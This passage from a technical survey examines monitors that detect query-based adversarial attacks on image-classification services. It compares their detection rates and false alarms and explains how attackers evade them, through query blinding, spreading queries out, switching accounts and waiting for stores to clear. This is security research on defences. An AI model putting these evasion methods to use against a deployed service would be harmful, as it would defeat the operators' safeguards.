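Operators also delete query histories. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) present a monitor whose operator clears the store of past queries every day or two (this Li is not the Li behind QEBA). They calculated how long an attack would take if the attacker stopped at each rejection and waited for the next clearing. The fastest attack, HopSkipJump, needed 1,092 clearings to make 1,125 queries, or roughly one query per clearing. With daily clearing, that would take about three years. At the same rate, the 20 or so queries that DPAttack averaged on commercial services would take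 less than three weeks, although DPAttack had an easier goal.

Finally, some attackers may accept any mistake. The classifier that Chen and colleagues used was 92% accurate, so someone who sends it unrelated photographs can expect an error after about 13 of them. None of those photographs is an adversarial example, and there is no reason for a monitor to flag them.

### Leaving transfer attacks to training

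Chen and colleagues propose to monitor for searches and to train the model itself against transfer attacks. They used *ensemble adversarial training*, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made on several other networks. To test it, they made new examples on a network that had played no part in the training, using CIFAR-10 and an L∞ limit of 0.05:

| Training | Errors on unaltered pictures | One-step gradient attack | Carlini–Wagner attack, untargeted | Carlini–Wagner attack, targeted |
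|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8% | 73.8% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 14.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 1.0% |

The last three columns give the attacks' success rates. Training stopped most of the transfer attacks but nearly doubled the errors for honest customers. The monitor still worked on the retrained model. The Boundary Attack succeeded in 95% of attempts, but each success set off 391 detections on average.

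*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) divides the work in the same way and loses much less accuracy. The researchers train the model on attacks made with three or four publicly available models, then test it against 11 attack methods using 24 public models and report its accuracy under the worst combination of method and public model. On ImageNet, their model kept about 62% accuracy, compared with 36% for the best model trained against attackers with full access. On unaltered pictures it scored 78.6%, close to the 80.4% of an undefended model.

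These results assume that the attacker can't run a search on the target, which the monitor or some other defence must prevent. They also assume that the attacker can't train a model, which excludes the substitute training described in the previous section. Even under these assumptions, the strongest transfer attack fooled the model on about a fifth of the pictures it normally gets right. An attacker can choose between searching and transferring, so the combination protects no better than the weaker of its two parts.

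### Measuring a monitor

A classifier's accuracy under attack says little about a monitor, which may flag an attack early or late, once or constantly. Four measures cover these differences:

- The *attack detection rate* is the share of attacks that the monitor flags at least once before they produce an adversarial example.
- *Queries before detection* is the number of queries that an attacker gets to send before the monitor first flags the attack.
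- *Query coverage* is the share of an attack's queries that the monitor flags.
- *Accounts used* is the number of accounts an attacker goes through before the attack succeeds.

A monitor that flags everything scores perfectly on the first three measures and maximizes the fourth, so all four need to be reported with a false positive rate.

Li and colleagues compared Blacklight with the 2019 detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner on CIFAR-10. Both detected the attacks before they succeeded, but their results on the other measures differed greatly. Each cell below gives the 2019 detector's result first and Blacklight's second. The last column shows the share of attacks that succeeded within 100,000 queries when the operator rejected every flagged query and did nothing else.

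| Attack | Query coverage | Queries before detection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 1.8% / 98.4% | 52 / 2 | 97% / 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% / 68.8% | 54 / 28 | 82% / 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% / 96.4% | 52 / 6 | 100% / 0% |

The 2019 detector has low coverage because it empties its store of queries after each detection. As *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out, a detector that does this and compares each query with its k nearest neighbours can't flag more than one query in k + 1. Here k is 50, so coverage can't exceed 2%. In the original tests by Chen and colleagues, the Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections, the most the detector's design allows.

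Whether low coverage matters depends on what the operator does after a detection. If the operator only rejects the flagged query, the attacker loses one query in 51 and carries on. If the operator closes the account, as Chen and colleagues intended, a HopSkipJump attack of 957 queries, the median in Li and colleagues' tests, could get up to 18 accounts closed. The last column therefore shows how the 2019 detector performs when the operator only rejects flagged queries, a response it was not designed for. Li and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that attackers can open many accounts and pass partial results between them.

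A monitor that flags accounts can also detect an attack without finding all of it. When Khilar's first cross-account monitor raised a correct alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

The number of queries a monitor needs to detect an attack should be compared with the number the attack needs to succeed. Wang and colleagues report that their monitor flags an average of 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. The method in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* took an average of 20 queries to detect attacks on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. A delay of 45 queries hardly matters against an attack that takes thousands. However, DPAttack needed a median of only 39 queries on an ImageNet classifier, so a monitor with that delay would be too late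 for about half of its attacks.

Having to open many accounts deters an attacker less when each account is cheap. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes it as a success that one monitor, SEAT, can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model. That may deter someone who needs a new credit card for each account, but it would not deter the people behind the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Khilar.

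## Detecting queries that resemble earlier ones

Monitors that look for near-duplicate queries nearly all share one layout. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, divide them into four parts placed in front of the classifier:

- The *feature extractor* turns each input into a description that is quicker to compare, such as a short list of numbers or a set of hashes.
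- The *query store* holds the descriptions of earlier queries, up to some limit.
- The *similarity test* measures how far the new description is from the nearest stored ones.
- The *action* is what the operator does about a collision, for instance rejecting the query or closing the account.

A query that causes no collision goes to the classifier and gets an ordinary answer. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, the designs differ mainly in their feature extractors. They also differ in whose queries they store together, which matters a lot if attackers can open many accounts.

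### Averaging over 50 neighbours

The 2019 detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner keeps a separate store for each account. Its feature extractor is a small neural network, the *similarity encoder*, which turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture into 256. For each new query x, the detector finds the 50 nearest encodings in the account's history and averages their distances:

average distance = (‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(x₅₀)‖) / 50

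Here E is the encoder, x₁ to x₅₀ are the 50 nearest earlier queries, and ‖ ‖ is the L2 distance. The detector flags the query if the average falls below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on two kinds of pairs. In a matching pair, one picture is an altered copy of the other, perhaps shifted, rotated or brightened. In a non-matching pair, the pictures are unrelated. Training minimizes

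(distance in the matching pair)² + max(0, 10 − (distance in the non-matching pair)²)

If the matching pictures are 0.5 apart and the unrelated ones are 2 apart, the total is 0.25 + 6 = 6.25. The encoder can lower this total by mapping the matching pictures closer together or the unrelated ones further apart. Once the unrelated pictures are √10 (about 3.2) apart, the second term is zero, and moving them further apart doesn't lower the total.

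Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that sending the whole training set in random order would flag 0.1% of the pictures. This false positive rate applies to single harmless queries, and they concede that a real service may need a lower one. Averaging over more neighbours permits a looser threshold at the same false positive rate, but it also delays the first possible detection. The benefit levelled off at about 50 neighbours, so they chose 50. An attack that succeeds within 50 queries on one account therefore never triggers the detector.

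The attacks of 2019 took far longer. Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with label-only access and an L∞ limit of 0.05, and every attack succeeded in the end. Because the detector empties its store each time it fires, it can fire at most once every 51 queries, and the Boundary Attack's 288 detections in 14,720 queries match that limit, as mentioned earlier. The label-only version of NES averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. Its largest possible number of detections is

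325,200 / 51 = 6,376.5

The detector therefore caught NES at the maximum rate too (the slight excess comes from rounding). NES caused 22 times as many detections only because it sent 22 times as many queries. The number of detections thus reflects an attack's length more than how well the detector recognises it, and a shorter attack uses up fewer accounts even if the detector misses nothing.

These attacks were easy to recognise. The points that NES samples around an image have an average pixel distance of 0.032 to their 50 nearest neighbours. A detector that used pixel distance instead of the encoder could set its threshold at 5.07, about 160 times that distance, with the same false positive rate.

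*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* applied the same design to a different misuse, adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker searches for a patterned frame that makes an image classifier do another job, such as sorting photographs of skin lesions. The queries show many different lesions inside nearly the same frame, so they resemble each other less than the queries in a search around one picture. The detector still raised alarms at 83% to 97% of the maximum rate when the attacker ran the search directly on the target model.

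### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues also attacked their own detector. They introduced *query blinding*, which alters each query so that it looks unrelated to the others while its answer stays useful. A *blinding function* turns the intended query x into a different-looking input x′. A *revealing function* then estimates f(x), the answer the attacker wants, from f(x′), the answer the model gives. For simple changes to a picture, the attacker assumes that the two answers are the same, since a slightly rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat.

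Feng and colleagues explain that a stronger alteration hides the query better but also disturbs the model's answer more. The attacker is trying to measure the effect of a tiny step, but the label may change because of an alteration such as a rotation rather than because of the step.

Chen and colleagues tested eight ordinary image changes on a version of NES that takes fewer queries and succeeds less often. The table shows some of the results and those for an *auto-encoder*, a neural network they trained to produce widely differing versions of a picture that keep its label. The mild changes move a picture by an L2 distance of about 2.3 and the strong ones by about 5.1. The column of possible detections gives the number of queries divided by 51.

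| Alteration | Success rate | Average queries | Possible detections | Detections with the encoder | Detections with pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, mild | 7% | 6,130 | 120 | 119 | 119 |
| Brightness, mild | 55% | 13,500 | 265 | 264 | 263 |
| Brightness, strong | 43% | 24,500 | 480 | 481 | 60 |
| Contrast, strong | 37% | 19,100 | 375 | 375 | 85 |
| Auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 263 | 97 | 12 |

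Among the image changes with which the attack ever succeeded, cropping triggered the fewest detections before success, an average of 119. Even pixel distance worked well enough against mild changes. Against strong changes, it missed most of the possible detections, while the encoder still detected the attack at the maximum rate.

The auto-encoder was the only alteration that made the full detector fire much less often, about once every 138 queries instead of once every 51. An attacker using it would still lose 97 accounts for one adversarial example. Chen and colleagues had trained the detector's encoder on the same eight image changes, so its success against them is unsurprising. The auto-encoder's result better shows how the detector handles an alteration it was not trained on.

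Blinding helped the Boundary Attack less. With brightness changes, its success rate fell from 100% to 2% because the altered answers distorted its estimate of the boundary's shape and it shortened its steps too soon. With the auto-encoder, it succeeded in 61% of attempts and set off 240 detections on average.

All these results are for label-only access. Chen and colleagues report, however, that a blinded attack with score access succeeded against their detector. Scores are detailed enough for the attacker to estimate the answer at one point from answers at more distant points, so the queries no longer have to be close together.

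### Blacklight's fingerprints

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to compare each query with those of all accounts, which requires a much faster search. It relies on a *one-way hash function*, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, the slightest change gives an unrelated one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the number to the input. A hash of a whole picture would therefore identify only exact copies. Blacklight instead rounds the pixel values and hashes many short pieces:

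1. Round each value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, to a multiple of 50.
2. Write the picture out as one long row and hash every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 such runs.
3. Keep the 50 largest hashes as the picture's *fingerprint*.
4. Flag the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

For a small example, take a grey picture of eight pixels, runs of three values and a fingerprint of three hashes, with two shared hashes counting as a collision. The stored picture has the values 112, 108, 203, 61, 14, 123, 207 and 160. The new query has the values 115, 104, 206, 57, 17, 127, 203 and 163. Every pixel has changed by 3 or 4, but rounding removes all the changes except one. The sixth pixel has gone from 123 to 127, so it now rounds to 150 instead of 100. The hashes in the table are invented:

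| Run | Stored picture | Hash | New query | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100, 200 | 71 | 100, 100, 200 | 71 |
| 2 | 100, 200, 50 | 18 | 100, 200, 50 | 18 |
| 3 | 200, 50, 0 | 94 | 200, 50, 0 | 94 |
| 4 | 50, 0, 100 | 35 | 50, 0, 150 | 27 |
| 5 | 0, 100, 200 | 82 | 0, 150, 200 | 63 |
| 6 | 100, 200, 150 | 40 | 150, 200, 150 | 9 |

The stored fingerprint is 94, 82 and 71, and the new one is 94, 71 and 63. They share two hashes, so the query collides with the stored picture. Selecting the largest hashes from each picture means the two fingerprints tend to contain the same ones. Fingerprints made of three random hashes from each picture would have shared fewer than one on average.

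The operator also mixes a secret random value, called a *salt*, into every hash. An attacker who knows the method but not the salt can't compute which hashes are largest, so they can't tell which pixels the fingerprint depends on. The hashes don't record where in the picture a run was, so shifting the picture slightly sideways leaves many of them unchanged.

A rough calculation shows why Blacklight detects NES so easily. With its usual σ of 0.001, NES changes each value by about 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 255. If the values are evenly spread, about one in 250 then rounds differently, and a run of 20 stays the same about 92% of the time. But if every value changes by 0.05 of the full range, a common perturbation limit, about a quarter of them round differently and hardly any run stays the same. Blacklight therefore detects an attack by the closeness of neighbouring queries, and the adversarial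 example need not match the original picture.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight flagged every attack before it succeeded, in most cases after 2 to 6 queries. HopSkipJump on ImageNet took 7, and the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48 because it starts from an unrelated picture. Blacklight flagged 62% to 95% of the queries in the Boundary Attack and at least 95% in the others. With the threshold at 25 shared hashes, it flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless test pictures. In the 2022 revision, they tested eight attacks and reported detection after 2 to 9 queries, or just under 50 for the Boundary Attack.

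In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, Blacklight stopped all persistent attackers, who continue after each rejection, while most of them succeeded against the 2019 detector. None got past Blacklight on the other three classifiers either, but some of those results are weak evidence, because in 7 of the 20 combinations of attack and classifier, fewer than half the attacks would have finished within 100,000 queries even without a detector. The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing because the median attack there needed only 760 to 6,447 queries without a detector.

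High coverage only partly explains these results. Blacklight did not flag 31% of the Boundary Attack's queries on CIFAR-10. If that share held throughout, a persistent attacker would get about 31,000 answers, 15 times as many as the median attack needs. Yet no attack succeeded, probably because Blacklight answers queries that are unlike any earlier ones and rejects the close comparisons the search depends on. The attacks were also not built to handle rejections. When Feng and colleagues adapted six attacks to handle them, the best attacks' success rates rose to almost 100% against Blacklight and three other monitors.

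Li and colleagues had also tried blinding, by adding noise to the queries or by shifting, rotating and zooming them. They ran 20 attacks for each setting on CIFAR-10, and Blacklight flagged every one that succeeded. This shows that Blacklight detected these attacks at some point, but not that it would have stopped them. NES, for example, succeeded in all 20 attempts with shifted queries.

### Separate and shared stores

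If each account has its own store of earlier queries, each store is small and customers can't set off false alarms for each other. In a shared store, a popular photograph causes a collision when a second honest customer uploads it.

But separate stores can miss a search that the attacker spreads over many accounts. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an attack of 328 queries against the 2019 detector. The detector flagged 6 queries, the attacker changed accounts after each flag, and the model answered the other 322.

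Running the 2019 detector on a single store for all accounts is the obvious remedy, but it is slow because the detector must measure the distance from each new query to every stored one. With a million CIFAR-10 pictures in the store, Li and colleagues found that this took about 240 times as long as classifying the picture, while PRADA, which examines the distribution of distances between queries, took 68 times as long.

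Blacklight avoids these comparisons with a lookup table that lists, for each hash, the earlier queries whose fingerprints contain it. In the example above, the monitor would look up 94, 71 and 63 and count how often each earlier query appears. The full version needs 50 lookups, however many queries are stored. In tests on a desktop computer, Li and colleagues matched a fingerprint against 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds, and the time hardly grew as more were stored.

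### Perceptual hashes and learned encoders

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) keeps the shared store and the rejections but replaces the one-way hash with a *perceptual hash*, which is designed to change only a little when the picture does. The monitor can then measure the share of positions at which two hashes differ, whereas one-way hashes only show whether there is a match.

As Feng and colleagues describe it, PIHA first smooths the picture and converts its colours to a format such as HSV, which separates hue from brightness. It then divides the picture into blocks and computes local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel's neighbours are at least as bright as the pixel. If a pixel's value is 50 and four of its neighbours are 60, 40, 55 and 45, the pattern is 1, 0, 1, 0. Adding 10 to all five values doesn't change the pattern, although it could change how Blacklight rounds many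 of them.

Wang and colleagues returned to a neural network as the feature extractor in AdvQDet. They fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of pictures and captions, using matching pairs of ImageNet pictures. Each pair consisted of two altered copies of one photograph, and in some pairs both copies also carried adversarial perturbations, to make the encoder harder to fool. AdvQDet describes each query with 512 numbers and flags it if its cosine similarity to any stored query exceeds 0.95 for small pictures or 0.90 for larger ones. The operator can then return the stored answer to the earlier query, which gives the attacker no new information.

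Wang and colleagues compared the three monitors on seven attacks and five collections of pictures, with a shared store for each monitor. The averages over the 35 combinations favour AdvQDet strongly:

| Monitor | Detected within 3 queries | Detected within 5 queries | Average queries to detection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 49% | 50% | 27.1 | 1% |
| PIHA | 32% | 39% | 51.0 | 5% |
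| AdvQDet | 97% | 99% | 2.7 | 0% |

These averages make Blacklight look slower than it usually was. It took 238 to 297 queries to detect the Boundary Attack on the three datasets of larger images, but averaged 5.3 queries on the other 32 combinations. Its detection rate within five queries was close to zero against HopSkipJump, QEBA and SurFree because it usually needed 7 to 11 queries, which is still far fewer than these attacks need to succeed.

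The ImageNet results show clear differences between the monitors. The second column gives the average number of queries without a monitor. The other columns give the average number of queries until detection, followed by the share of attacks that succeeded despite the monitor.

| Attack | Queries without a monitor | Blacklight | PIHA | AdvQDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 5,777 | 238 / 4% | 229 / 8% | 3.0 / 0% |
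| NES | 13,277 | 3.1 / 0% | 267 / 10% | 2.5 / 0% |
| Square Attack | 108 | 2.0 / 0% | 9.1 / 30% | 2.0 / 0% |
| SurFree | 535 | 9.0 / 0% | 9.7 / 0% | 2.0 / 0% |

AdvQDet's clearest advantage over Blacklight is against the Boundary Attack. PIHA has a more serious weakness, since it let Square Attack succeed on 28% to 30% of images in three of the five datasets. The figures depend partly on how the researchers set up the attacks. Li and colleagues reported that Blacklight detected the Boundary Attack on ImageNet after 48 queries, a fifth of the number Wang and colleagues found, and that no attack succeeded.

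AdvQDet's encoder worked on all five datasets after tuning on ImageNet alone, while the encoder of Chen and colleagues was specific to CIFAR-10. But an encoder trained to ignore crops, rotations and noise may also place two benign photographs of the same building close together, because photographs taken from slightly different positions differ in roughly these ways.

### Storage, speed and privacy

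These monitors store a compact representation of each picture instead of the picture itself. An uncompressed colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150,000 bytes. The 2019 detector's encoding takes 512 bytes at 16 bits per number. A Blacklight fingerprint consists of 50 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,600 bytes. (Li and colleagues give 160 bytes at one point, but their total of 2 GB for a million queries fits the larger figure.) AdvQDet's description takes 2,048 bytes, or half that at lower precision.

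Storage is therefore cheap. Chen and colleagues considered a customer who continuously sends 1,800 queries a minute, the limit on Google's image service at the time. Keeping 100 hours of that customer's queries would take 5.5 GB and cost the operator 14 cents a month.

Searching the store is harder for the largest services. According to Li and colleagues, Facebook's moderation systems process about 300 million images a day, or roughly 3,500 a second. AdvQDet's descriptions of one day's images would take up about 600 GB. Wang and colleagues needed 8.3 milliseconds to compare one query with a million others on a single graphics card, or 2.6 milliseconds at lower precision. At the same rate, comparing one query with 300 million others would take 2.5 or 0.8 seconds. Wang and colleagues point to approximate search methods that skip most of the comparisons, but they did not measure how those methods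 would affect detection. Blacklight's lookup table suits such volumes better.

Storing descriptions instead of pictures also reduces the risk to customers' privacy, which was one reason Chen and colleagues gave for using an encoder. Some risk remains, because encodings still reveal which customers sent similar pictures, and anyone who obtains Blacklight's salt can check whether a particular picture is in the store by computing its fingerprint.

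Clearing the store often limits the privacy risk and the computation needed to search it, but the detector can't compare new queries with those it has deleted. Blacklight's operator also changes the salt at each clearing. An attacker who waits for the next daily clearing after each rejection would need about six years for the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10 and about 31 for NES with scores, compared with the three years mentioned earlier for HopSkipJump.

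Chen and colleagues made a similar estimate for their own detector, using the auto-encoder attack, which set it off 97 times. They assumed that the attacker knows in advance which queries would set off the detector. If the detector stores queries for 100 hours, waiting for the store to empty 97 times takes 9,700 hours, or about 13 months. If it stores the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated queries each time. That takes 970,000 queries, which would cost $1,455 at Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000, compared with about $20 for the best attack when there is no detector.

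## The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms

All of these monitors depend on a similarity threshold τ, the distance below which a new query counts as a collision. Raising τ catches more attack queries but also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose five attack queries lie 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 7 from their nearest stored pictures, and five harmless queries lie 2, 6, 8, 9 and 12 from theirs. With τ at 1.5, the monitor flags three attack queries and no harmless ones. With τ at 4, it flags four attack queries and one harmless one, and with τ at 7.5, it flags all five attack queries and two harmless ones. No threshold separates the two groups, because their distances overlap. Moving the threshold only trades missed attacks for false alarms or the reverse, though a better feature extractor might reduce the overlap.

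Li and colleagues measured this trade-off for Blacklight on CIFAR-10. When they lowered the threshold for flagging a query from 25 shared hashes to 15, the share of harmless pictures flagged rose from 0.0% to 0.74%. Against attackers allowed four times the usual perturbation, Blacklight's detection rate rose from 40% to 95% for Boundary Attack but stayed at 40% for HopSkipJump. At the usual perturbation limit, Blacklight detected every attack with either threshold, so lowering it would only have added false alarms.

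### From single queries to whole accounts

A false positive rate of 0.74% per query sounds low, but customers send many queries. If the monitor flags each harmless query independently with probability p, a customer who sends n of them gets at least one flag with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Harmless queries flagged | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74% | 52% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
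| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The middle row shows the false-alarm rate that Chen and colleagues chose for their 2019 detector. If the operator closed an account at the first flag, 63% of honest customers who send 1,000 queries would lose their accounts. Reducing that share to 1% would require a false-alarm rate 100 times lower.

In practice, flags on one customer's queries are not independent. Suppose 1,000 customers send 1,000 queries each, and the monitor flags 1,000 of the million queries (0.1%). If the flags fall independently, about 632 customers get at least one. If they come in bursts of 50, each on one customer's similar pictures, at most 20 customers are flagged. Clustering therefore reduces the number of customers flagged, but those customers will probably be flagged again because their ordinary work involves sending similar pictures.

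Chen and colleagues set their threshold using training pictures in random order, which breaks up any bursts of similar pictures. Their false-alarm rate of 0.1% is a reasonable estimate for customers who send unrelated pictures, but not for one who runs a security camera.

### When attackers are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if few customers are attackers. Suppose 10 of 100,000 customers are attackers, and the monitor flags all 10 along with 1% of the honest customers. It then flags about 1,000 honest customers, so 99% of the flagged customers are honest.

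The same calculation works for queries. If a share π of all queries belongs to attacks, and the monitor flags a share c of those and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct is

cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π))

In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the Li behind Blacklight) tested Blacklight on traffic in which 1% of the queries came from attacks. For the NES attack on ImageNet, Blacklight flagged 98% of the attack queries and 0.14% of the harmless ones, so 88% of the flagged queries came from attacks. If attacks made up only 0.01% of the traffic and the two detection rates stayed the same, fewer than 7% of the flagged queries would come from attacks.

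Blacklight's worst result was against the Boundary Attack on handwritten digits, where it flagged 60% of the attack queries and 13% of the harmless ones, so only 4% of its flags were correct. During the other five attacks on digits, it flagged at most 0.08% of harmless queries. Presumably the Boundary Attack's queries filled the shared store with pictures that ordinary digits then matched. If so, one customer's attack can cause false alarms for other customers.

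### Harmless traffic that looks like a search

Several ordinary uses of an image service produce runs of similar queries:

- **Video frames:** a fixed camera sends nearly the same picture many times a minute.
- **Burst photographs:** a phone takes ten pictures of one scene and uploads them all.
- **Retries:** a program that gets no answer in time sends the same picture again.
- **Edited drafts:** a seller whose product photograph gets the wrong label crops or brightens it and tries again.
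- **Robustness tests:** a developer adds noise to a picture to see when the label changes, or runs a published attack.

Retries are the easiest to handle, because the operator can return the stored answer. Robustness tests are the hardest, because a developer who runs HopSkipJump sends the same queries as an attacker who runs it. No monitor can distinguish the two from the queries alone, so the operator would have to know who the developer is.

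Li, Zhang and colleagues tested how video affects false alarms by treating each frame of 100 randomly chosen YouTube face videos as a harmless query, and repeated the test ten times. Blacklight flagged 31.7% of the frames and PIHA 23.7%. In the same paper's tests on separate celebrity portraits, Blacklight flagged at most 0.09% of the harmless queries.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* compares whole sequences of 50 queries. The researchers ran Blacklight with its recommended settings and again after tuning it for the best overall accuracy. The table gives the number of sequences flagged out of 100 of each kind:

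| Sequence | CIFAR-10, recommended | CIFAR-10, tuned | ImageNet, recommended | ImageNet, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 53 | 100 | 41 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one picture | 97 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

With the recommended settings, the false positive rate per sequence on CIFAR-10 could range from 0% to 100%, depending on what customers send. The tuned version raised no false alarms but missed about half of the attacks. Small false positive rates per query also add up quickly over a sequence. A rate of 0.4% per query would produce the 18 flagged sequences of unrelated ImageNet pictures, if one flag is enough to mark a sequence and the flags are independent.

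### An upper bound on detection

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how many attack queries a similarity monitor can detect at a given false positive rate. Its simplest model is easiest to follow when each picture is a single number. The monitor rounds each query to the nearest whole number and flags it if a stored query rounds to the same number. Harmless pictures lie close to different whole numbers, while the attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to a single picture.

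If that picture is at 3, the monitor misses a query only when the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction. It therefore misses 5% of the queries when β is 0.25, 32% when β is 0.5 and 62% when β is 1. Coarser rounding would detect more queries, but it would also give neighbouring harmless pictures the same number.

The general version assumes that the feature extractor H roughly preserves distances, so that for any two pictures

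K_L·‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U·‖x₁ − x₂‖

where K_L and K_U are constants. If M is the average distance between two harmless pictures and f is the false positive rate, then

detection rate ≤ probability that the noise is shorter than (K_U/K_L)·M/(1 − f)

The proof first shows that τ can't exceed K_U·M/(1 − f), because a higher threshold would flag too many harmless pairs. It then shows that the monitor can't flag noise longer than τ/K_L, because the extractor keeps pictures separated by such noise more than τ apart.

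At realistic false positive rates, this bound rules out very little. If K_U equals K_L and harmless CIFAR-10 pictures are 20 apart on average, the longest noise the monitor could detect is 20.02 for an f of 0.1% and 21.05 for an f of 5%, so a 50-fold increase in f raises the limit by only about 5%. Noise in 3,072 numbers has a length of about 55β, so the bound permits almost perfect detection until β reaches 0.36, more than a third of the brightness range. The bound depends mainly on how far apart harmless pictures are compared with the attacker's queries.

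In the theorem, f is also the chance that two particular harmless pictures collide, but a monitor compares each query with every picture in its store. If f is one in a million and the comparisons are independent, a new harmless query has a 63% chance of colliding with at least one picture in a store of a million.

Hooda and colleagues concede that the extractors of Blacklight and PIHA don't meet the assumption, because their outputs change in jumps. They also suggest that a higher K_U/K_L allows better detection. PIHA seems to have a higher ratio than Blacklight, and it did detect more at equal false positive rates on ImageNet. But a higher ratio only raises the upper bound, and it means the extractor distorts distances more.

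The paper's measurements are better evidence of the trade-off than its bound. Hooda and colleagues estimated false positive rates for both monitors from up to a million pictures, and detection rates by adding noise to 100 pictures. Raising the detection rate always raised the false positive rate, and the same detection rate required more false positives when the attack's queries were more widely spaced. On ImageNet, both monitors did much worse once β exceeded 0.01, which is far below the level where the bound would begin to matter.

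### What distance costs the attacker

An attacker who spreads the queries out to avoid detection increases the bias in the measured slopes, and a large enough bias reverses their sign. For example, a loss of 3a − 20a³ has a true slope of 3 at a = 0, but queries at a distance σ on either side give a slope of 3 − 20σ². The measured slope is 2.2 when σ is 0.2 and −0.2 when σ is 0.4, so at 0.4 the attacker would step in the wrong direction.

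Hooda and colleagues found the same effect on real classifiers, where steps along gradients estimated with a larger β raised the loss less. They also offer a theorem for this, but as printed it can't hold for very small β, because it implies that the estimate almost certainly has the right length just as that length shrinks to zero.

Spreading the queries does not always hurt the attacker. On a service that rounds its scores, the best distance between queries may be well above the attack's default. In the earlier example, 0.05 worked better than 0.001, so a monitor that only made the attacker increase the distance to 0.05 would not hinder the attack.

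Li and colleagues tested the cost by adding random noise to every query in attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of 20 attacks that succeeded, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

| Standard deviation of the noise | NES with scores | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As noise increased, HopSkipJump's performance dropped first, probably because it compares points that are extremely close together. The Boundary Attack tolerated about ten times as much noise as NES.

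Stronger query blinding can also increase the number of queries an attack needs. In the tests described earlier, NES needed almost twice as many queries with strong brightness changes as with mild ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to less precise gradient estimates, and note that a longer attack gives the detector more chances to catch it.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

An unmodified attack is a poor test of a detection threshold because it wasn't designed to evade detection. The original NES, for example, samples points only about 0.03 apart in pixel distance. Thresholds of 0.05 and 5 would both flag these queries, so they would appear equally secure. But Chen and colleagues found that NES still worked reasonably well when the average distance was 2.32, which a threshold of 0.05 would miss and a threshold of 5 would catch.

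Li, Zhang and colleagues report that attackers who adapt to a monitor's responses have defeated similarity detectors that scored almost perfectly in earlier tests. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) describe the same pattern for defences against adversarial examples in general.

A detection rate against unmodified attacks therefore doesn't measure security. Chen and colleagues called such tests insufficient in 2019, so they attacked their own detector. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that researchers can measure the trade-off reliably only with a properly adaptive attacker. For each threshold, a tester would need to find the best attack and report its success rate and query count, together with the false positive rate on traffic that includes video and edited pictures. The measured success rate is still only a lower limit, since a real attacker may find a better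 method.

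## Detecting the order and structure of a search

Blacklight (Li and colleagues) and PIHA flag a query when it closely matches a single earlier one. An attacker who keeps every match just below the threshold evades both, even though the queries still follow the pattern of a search. HopSkipJump, for example, repeatedly samples points around its current picture and then moves, whether the points are close together or far apart. Other monitors look for this pattern in the links between queries, in the changes from one query to the next, or in the model's scores.

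### Lines and near ties

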